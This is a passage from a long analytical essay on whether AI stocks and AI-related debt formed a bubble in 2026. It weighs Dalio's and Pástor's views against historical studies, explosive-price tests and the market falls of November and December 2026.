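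The simplest way to borrow is to sell bonds. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's November estimate that hyperscalers would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The usual buyers are insurers, pension funds and bond funds. So far they have had little reason to worry about being repaid, since most hyperscalers have little debt for their size and are rated AA- or better.

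Companies with poor credit ratings have to pay more interest to borrow, and their bonds are called high-yield bonds. AI companies accounted for 41 per cent of new American high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced old debt. They had made up only 1 per cent of the main high-yield index at the end of 2025, so the money at risk was still small, but it was growing very quickly.

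Much of what the companies owe does not count as debt in their accounts. Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other goods, and has signed $131 billion of leases that have not yet started. Together these equal more than six years of its operating cash flow at the 2026 rate. It has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it must pay only if they cannot. The Bank of England puts the debts and promises of all the hyperscalers at more than $4 trillion. The companies expect to use most of what they have agreed to buy, so this total is not a forecast of losses. But they sized these promises for fast growth in AI, and a company can cut its plans for new data centres more easily than it can get out of a signed contract.

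Separate financing vehicles make technology companies' financial position harder to see. Meta is paying 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, according to Fitzgerald. Outside investors are providing the other $33 billion or so, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. A vehicle like this can borrow against the future rent, and the debt belongs to the vehicle, not the technology company. The lenders' safety then depends on the contract terms, such as how long the tenant has to stay and what it owes if it leaves early.

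Private credit funds supply a growing part of the money. They lend directly to companies and often raise their own money from insurers and pension funds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025. Banks also lend to data-centre projects, but some want to reduce their exposure. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly tried to sell portfolios of AI loans, and the Spanish bank BBVA has considered passing on the risk of about €500 million of data-centre lending. Such deals move the risk to another investor, possibly a fund that has borrowed from a different bank.

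The loans may also outlast the assets they pay for. Most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years and has financed buildings, which last much longer than chips. But a building that cannot power and cool the newest chips may lose its value early. JPMorgan estimates that the chips could need over $2 trillion of finance in the next five years. Lenders will have to either accept much shorter loans than they usually prefer or risk having worthless chips as security.

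### Why losses on debt spread further

Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which shareholders provide 20 and a credit fund lends 80. If its value drops to 70, the shareholders lose everything and the fund loses 10. If shareholders had paid the full 100, they would have lost 30, and there would have been no loan to default on.

Suppose the fund had borrowed 40 of its 80 from a bank that requires it to keep its debt at or below half the value of its assets. The assets are now worth 70 and the debt is still 40, so the fund has to sell 10 of assets to repay part of the loan. Few people want to buy data-centre loans then, so it sells something else, perhaps bonds of a healthy company that has nothing to do with AI. The price of those bonds falls too, and other funds that own them come under pressure from their own banks.

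Past crises fit this pattern. American shareholders lost trillions of dollars between 2000 and 2002, but the recession was mild. The losses on American mortgages a few years later were smaller, but heavily indebted banks and funds bore many of them, and a worldwide banking crisis followed. In a smaller example in November 2026, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found only limited effects on other markets.

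In July the Bank had modelled a much larger shock, in which American shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output ends up 2.2 per cent lower. Dearer credit causes about half of that loss, and lower share prices a little over a third. The Bank thought a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly. It had also tested British banks against shocks at least as severe, and they had enough capital to cope. These results apply to Britain, whose share market contains few AI companies. Lower share prices would probably do more harm in America, where households have much more of their wealth in AI shares.

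Shareholders' own debts could spread losses too, and on this measure the market looks worse than in 2000. By June 2026, Americans had borrowed a record $1.5 trillion from their brokers to buy shares. Boháč quotes an analyst at the trading platform eToro who puts this at 4.6 per cent of national income, compared with 3 per cent at the dot-com peak. The analyst does not think the debt proves there is a bubble. Hedge funds' borrowing from banks to buy shares also rose by around 40 per cent in a year. Of Dalio's six signs, borrowed money had the lowest reading in early 2024, so it is probably one of those that have changed most since.

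Other official bodies have become more worried. In the summer the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, compared the scale and speed of AI investment with earlier booms that ended badly. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) quotes it as seeing "potential downside risks in the near term". In October the IMF named an AI-driven fall in markets as one of three growing risks, and said higher government bond yields could bring AI share prices down. By November the Bank of England was calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also thought AI companies' demand for money might be pushing up interest rates around the world.

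That last point supports Dalio's argument about what ends a bubble, and his view of debt is largely the same as the column's. Dalio puts more emphasis on rising rates and forced share sales, while the column puts more on lenders' losses. A fall in AI revenue could cause both.

### Profits and uncertainty are separate defences

Pástor's models were meant to show that even a company without profits could reasonably have a high price. The claim that today's leaders are profitable does not come from those models and does little to support them, since a long record of steady profits leaves less of the uncertainty they rely on. If current profits are enough to justify Microsoft's price, defending it doesn't require an argument from uncertainty.

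Profits help to justify the share prices of chipmakers and hyperscalers, although the delayed cost of new equipment weakens that case. Uncertainty does more to justify the valuations of model developers. Furman makes a version of Pástor's argument when he talks about "small probabilities of infinity", by which he means that even a modest chance that Anthropic will dominate the world economy could justify its valuation.

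Neither defence helps lenders much. Shareholders' gains have no limit if AI does better than expected, but lenders receive at most the loan and the agreed interest. If the data centre in the earlier example, with its loan of 80, is certain to be worth 100 when the loan falls due, the lender receives 80, ignoring interest, and the shareholders keep 20. If it is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140, the average is still 100, but the lender receives either 60 or 80, an average of 70, and the shareholders receive either nothing or 60, an average of 30. The uncertainty that makes AI shares more valuable in Pástor's account therefore makes AI debt less valuable, and investors could be right to pay high prices for the shares while lenders are charging too little for the loans.

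## Whether a bubble can be recognised before it bursts

Dalio and Pástor differ most over whether anyone can tell a bubble from a high but reasonable price before the price falls. Dalio has built a gauge to do this. In Pástor and Veronesi's models, a steep rise, high volatility and a later crash can all happen without investor error, so none of them is proof of a bubble. Their Chicago colleague Eugene Fama doubts the word is useful. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" and argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline.

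Prices alone can't show whether shares are in a bubble, because every test for a bubble also assumes a model of fundamental value. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) proposes measuring the gap between a share's price and an estimate of its fundamental value. Suppose the share in the earlier examples, with a payout of 1 next year and a required return of 10 per cent, sells for 40. If growth is certain to be 6 per cent, the share is worth 25 and the price is 60 per cent too high. If growth is equally likely to be 4 or 8 per cent, the share is worth 33.3 and the price is 20 per cent too high. If growth is equally likely to be 3 or 9 per cent, the share is worth 57.1 and the price is 30 per cent too low.

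When a price and a model disagree, either could be wrong, and the test can't show which. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem, and Wang and Chen accept that their framework has it too. Cases like 3Com and Palm avoid it, because two different prices for the same future cash can't both be right, but such pairs are rare.

### Forty steep rises in American industries

One way round the problem is to ask what usually happens after a steep rise. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) searched 48 American industries for any whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They found 40 such rises between 1928 and 2012, and 21 were followed by a crash, which they defined as a fall of 40 per cent or more from any point in the next two years. Abroad, they found 107 such rises in 31 countries, of which 53 ended in a crash.

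| Average return after the rise (%) | US, one year | US, two years | Abroad, one year | Abroad, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industries that crashed | −5 | −42 | −23 | −38 |
| Industries that did not | 21 | 46 | 24 | 51 |
| All | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

After a steep rise in an industry's share prices, its average return was about the same as the market's, as Fama would expect. But the risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise. It was 20 per cent for American industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53 per cent at 100 points and 80 per cent at 150 points.

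Pástor's kind of uncertainty could produce much of this. In the earlier example with three possible growth rates, the price was most likely to fall, but the chance of a large gain in the third case made up for that. Greenwood and colleagues also avoid the hindsight problem in histories of technological revolutions, because they chose their cases by price rises that investors could see at the time.

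Some of the results fit Pástor's account less well. Over two years the 40 industries returned 10 percentage points less than safe Treasury bills, although shareholders should expect a reward for risk. That could be chance in so small a sample. Crashes were also more common than past volatility alone would imply. A further gain of 40 per cent became less likely after the largest rises, whereas Pástor's argument relies on the chance of very large gains.

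The best evidence for Dalio is that returns tended to be low after price rises in which volatility was increasing, companies were issuing many shares, prices were accelerating, or newer companies were outperforming older ones. At least five such characteristics still predicted returns after Greenwood and colleagues corrected for having tried many. If investors could have known this, they were paying too much. Share issues were one of the two triggers Dalio named in August. Sales growth did not distinguish the American industries that crashed from the others, so the rapid growth of AI revenue is less reassuring than it looks.

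Investors may recognise that a crash is likely without knowing when it will come. In the 21 American crashes, prices rose another 30 per cent on average after the study's alarm and peaked an average of six months after it. Computer hardware shares set off the alarm in March 1999 and more than doubled over the next 17 months. Health-care shares set it off in April 1978, gained 70 per cent in two years and did not crash.

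The sample is also smaller than it appears, because eight of the 21 American crashes belong to the booms that ended in 1929 and 2000. Even if all 40 cases were independent, a crash rate of 53 per cent would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The main index of chip shares rose by 97 per cent in the first half of 2026 alone, so chipmakers very probably met the study's conditions by the summer. On the historical record, they then had roughly an even chance of a 40 per cent fall by the middle of 2028, which is not enough to support Dalio's claim that the bursting point is close.

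### Tests for explosive prices

A second group of tests looks for prices that grow faster and faster. They draw on the theory of rational bubbles, in which people knowingly pay more than fundamental value because they expect to resell at a higher price. This excess, the bubble, pays no cash, so it has to grow at the full required return to be worth holding. Suppose the share worth 25 sells for 30. Its fundamental value grows by 6 per cent a year and the bubble of 5 grows by 10 per cent. Over thirty years, the bubble rises from 17 to 38 per cent of the price. The annual growth of the whole price starts at 6.7 per cent and climbs towards 10.

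Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, looked for this acceleration in the daily share prices of twelve large technology and chip companies. Leaving out some terms for recent price changes, they estimate

price today = a + δ × price yesterday + noise

If δ is 1, the price wanders without tending to accelerate. If δ is above 1, a higher price leads to larger gains, a pattern they call explosive. They first estimate δ from the early part of the data, then again each time they add a day. With n days of data, an episode begins when n(δ − 1) stays above log(n)/10 for two months, and ends when it stays below log(n)/2 for a month.

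Higher volatility can look like acceleration because it makes large price moves more common. If a share typically moves by 1 per cent a day, chance alone gives its monthly return a standard deviation of about 4.6 per cent, so a rise of 14 per cent in a month is very unusual. If it moves by 3 per cent a day, the standard deviation is nearly 14 per cent and such a rise is ordinary. An older test, which assumes constant volatility, found explosive prices at eleven of the twelve companies between 2022 and 2026, but also at ten of eleven between 2018 and 2020, so it is nearly useless as a warning.

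Sarkar and Wells's version, designed to allow for changing volatility, picked out only Tesla in the earlier period, but Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in the later one. About one in ten purely random series would exceed the threshold they used, so chance might account for about one of the six. The episodes at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still running when the data ended. Micron was the only company whose 95 per cent confidence interval for δ was entirely above 1. They found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, but did find one from April 1995 to September 2000.

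A share price can grow explosively without a bubble. The regression, as Sarkar and Wells set it out, uses the share price and no information about profits. With 1,000 days of data, a price that doubled perfectly smoothly would just reach the threshold for a new episode. Daily noise makes the threshold harder to reach in practice, but the share price of a company whose profits are multiplying could still reach it while being fair.

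The kind of uncertainty Pástor describes makes this more likely. Suppose investors in the example expect growth of 6 per cent, then learn over three years that it will be 7, then 8, then 9. With next year's payout still at 1, the share's value rises from 25 to 33.3, then 50, then 100. Each revision adds one percentage point to growth, but the price rises by 33, then 50, then 100 per cent. Sarkar and Wells cite the 2009 paper to explain why major innovations make payoffs harder to judge.

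The dates are also of limited use to an investor. Nvidia's episode runs from November 2023 to September 2024 in one part of the paper and from January to August 2024 in another. Either way, a "collapse" in this sense need not mean a loss, since Nvidia's shares had climbed to $147 by November 2024. Someone who sold the Nasdaq in April 1995, when the earlier episode began, would have sold below its October 2002 low. Even in simulations with an artificial bubble, the method found the start in only 66 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on how volatility behaved. The older test found it in 62 to 76 per cent.

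### Combining several methods

Since each method has a weakness, Wang and Chen propose using several together. They would first sort companies by their exposure to AI, then compare valuations with expected cash flows, test prices for explosive growth, measure hype and share issues, and check whether spending on data centres can pay for itself. One of their price tests looks for faster-than-exponential growth with increasingly frequent swings. Good news about growth can produce at least the faster-than-exponential rise, as in the sequence of 25, 33.3, 50 and 100.

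They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They suspect these dynamics among privately owned model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, but think revenue and high margins support much of the value of the largest listed suppliers. This is a judgement based on published figures, since they describe their empirical design as illustrative.

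Unlike Wang and Chen, Sarkar and Wells find their strongest results for chipmakers and Alphabet, which are among the companies with the best profits. They could not test the private developers that worry Wang and Chen most, because those companies had no daily share price. Both papers can be right, because fast-growing profits can cause explosive prices and a private valuation can be too high without moving much. But an investor who wanted to know which AI shares to avoid would get a different answer from each.

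Surveys of investors could help distinguish the two accounts where prices cannot. Wang and Chen cite theories in which people expect recent gains to continue. If buyers expected unusually high returns merely because prices had risen, that would support Dalio's view. Under Pástor's account, they would expect ordinary returns on average, with a very wide range of outcomes. A useful survey would therefore have to ask how likely investors thought extreme outcomes were, as well as what return they expected. Even then, it might miss the large investors who set prices.

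### The market after 6 October

The S&P 500 reached its record on 6 October, the day before Dalio spoke in Singapore, and had not passed it by early December. The largest moves came in November.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | Midterm voters had backed limits on data centres |
| 20 November | −3.7%, to 6,910 | −5.3%, to 22,618 | Doubts about AI spending and turmoil at Nvidia |
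| 27 November | +1.6%, to 7,298 | +2.3%, to 24,130 | Investors bought AI shares that had fallen |
| 4 December | −1.5%, to 7,297 | −2.4%, to 24,187 | OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing |

On 5 November the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of more than 10 per cent from a high (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The chip index lost 12.25 per cent that day (International Business Times, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*, 2026). The bank UBS estimates that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity that America is expected to add in 2028 (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

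The S&P 500 entered its own correction on 20 November after seven days of losses, and the Nasdaq was down for the year. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, report that Anthropic, which had gone public the day before at $83 a share in the largest offering ever, closed at $88.30 after briefly reaching $115.10. Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, reports that the following week was the market's best in more than a year. Even so, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008.

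AI shares fell again on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter. The S&P 500 closed almost exactly where it had a week earlier, at least 5 per cent below its record.

A fall of this size is easy to explain without a bubble. Suppose growth in the example is equally likely to be 4 or 8 per cent, and news lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50 to 40 per cent. The share price drops from 33.3 to 30, a loss of 10 per cent. New limits on data centres or disappointing revenue at OpenAI could reasonably change investors' estimates by that much. But the same news could also start to burst a bubble and produce the same index figures.

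Dalio's timing looks good so far. But he had been warning about AI shares for a year, and someone who warns often will sometimes do so near a peak. Rising interest rates, the trigger he expected, did not directly set off the falls of 20 November or 4 December. The yield on ten-year American government bonds dropped on both days, from 5.04 to 4.93 per cent and from 5.08 to 5.02, as investors bought safer assets. Yields near 5 per cent may still have made AI shares more vulnerable to bad news, and on 4 December market prices implied a chance of about 95 per cent that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again the following week. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the November fall worse by cutting their borrowing, which fits Dalio's account of forced selling, though on a small scale.

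### Beta and volatility in AI shares

The 2009 model predicts that, as large-scale adoption becomes likely, AI shares will not only fall but also become more volatile and have a higher beta, and that other shares will fall with them.

Volatility fits the model at least in November, when the chip index twice lost more than 10 per cent in a day. But Sarkar and Wells's charts for Nvidia and Broadcom from 2022 to 2026 show volatility repeatedly rising and falling, rather than the sustained rise one would expect from the model. Sarkar and Wells do not estimate beta, so the large daily moves have to serve as a rough substitute.

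The market moves of 20 November and 4 December do not fit Pástor's account well. On 20 November most shares outside technology rose. On 4 December technology shares in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8 per cent, but most other shares in the index held up better, and five of its eleven sectors avoided a loss. The risk looked largely confined to AI companies and their suppliers, much as it had been confined to bicycle makers in the 1890s.

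A beta measured against the S&P 500 could easily hide this. AI companies made up about half the value of the index in June. If the other half did not move on 20 November, the AI half must have fallen by about 7.4 per cent for the index to fall by 3.7 per cent. AI shares would then seem to have a beta of 2 against the index, although the rest of the market had not moved. A proper test would compare AI shares with the rest of the market, as Pástor and Veronesi compared the Nasdaq with the older exchanges.

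A few days are weak evidence either way. Falling bond yields may have supported other shares and hidden some of the damage. A share with 2 per cent growth gains about 1.4 per cent if its required return drops by 0.11 percentage points, as the ten-year yield did on 20 November. AI may also be too far from the point of adoption in the model for its risk to have spread. In that case the 2009 model does not explain the November fall, and the older argument about uncertain growth must explain it instead.

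### Economists and Gensler in November

Gary Gensler, the former securities regulator, was among the most certain, telling CNN that AI was "already a bubble", according to Wilkins (2026), *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*. Gensler argued that investors pay for the infrastructure of a new technology long before the revenue arrives, and that spending eventually levels off and shrinks, as it did after the electricity and Internet booms. 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判* (2026) adds that he thought circular financing and off-balance-sheet deals were hiding how much lenders could lose. He expected a recession like the one after the dot-com boom, but milder than the one in 2008.

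His dates do not quite agree. He told CNN that the downturn would probably start before the presidential election of November 2028. In an *Agents of Tech* interview posted on 20 November by Power and Consequences (2026), he expected "some breakage" in 18 to 30 months, or between May 2028 and May 2029. Both forecasts put the trouble well after the point that Dalio called close. His historical argument also has the hindsight problem that Pástor and Veronesi describe.

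Three economists who discussed AI on 12 November were less sure. Jared Bernstein called it "probably a bubble" because the technology companies' actual and planned spending far exceeded any plausible forecast of their earnings and they had begun to borrow so much. He still expected AI to raise productivity significantly. He had sold some of his holdings in the sector and owned no SpaceX shares.

Krugman described himself as "surprisingly uncertain". He had learned from the dot-com years that a technology can be very important while the companies that spend most on it capture little of the gain, which made today's valuations hard to understand. But he did not see the popular excitement of earlier booms, when bars showed financial news instead of sport and television had programmes about reselling houses for profit. Established companies were doing most of the spending this time. His observation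 about the public mood is reasonable, although Americans' record borrowing to buy shares suggests that ordinary investors were also taking part.

Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, thought the fall might be only a correction. He called the market a "self-correcting bubble", in which worry about high prices keeps them from rising too far, and noted that chipmakers had lower price-earnings ratios than the overall market. A low ratio can be a sign of caution, but it can also mean that investors expect profits to fall, which is a real possibility for companies that depend on a few customers' data-centre plans. The Czech investor Jan Vašík, quoted by Boháč, said that one can be certain of a bubble only afterwards.

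Jason Furman illustrated how hard it is to recognise a bubble. He said he changed his mind from one day to the next, and kept nearly all his financial assets in a fund that holds shares from around the world. In April 2017 he had called Tesla a bubble, because it was worth more than Ford or General Motors while making about a hundredth as many cars. Its shares had since risen by about 2,000 per cent, and he told Krugman and Bernstein that no future collapse could prove him right. The shares would have to fall by 95 per cent just to return to the price he had thought absurd. Sarkar and Wells also find a bubble in Tesla, but they date its start to June 2020, more than three years after Furman's warning.
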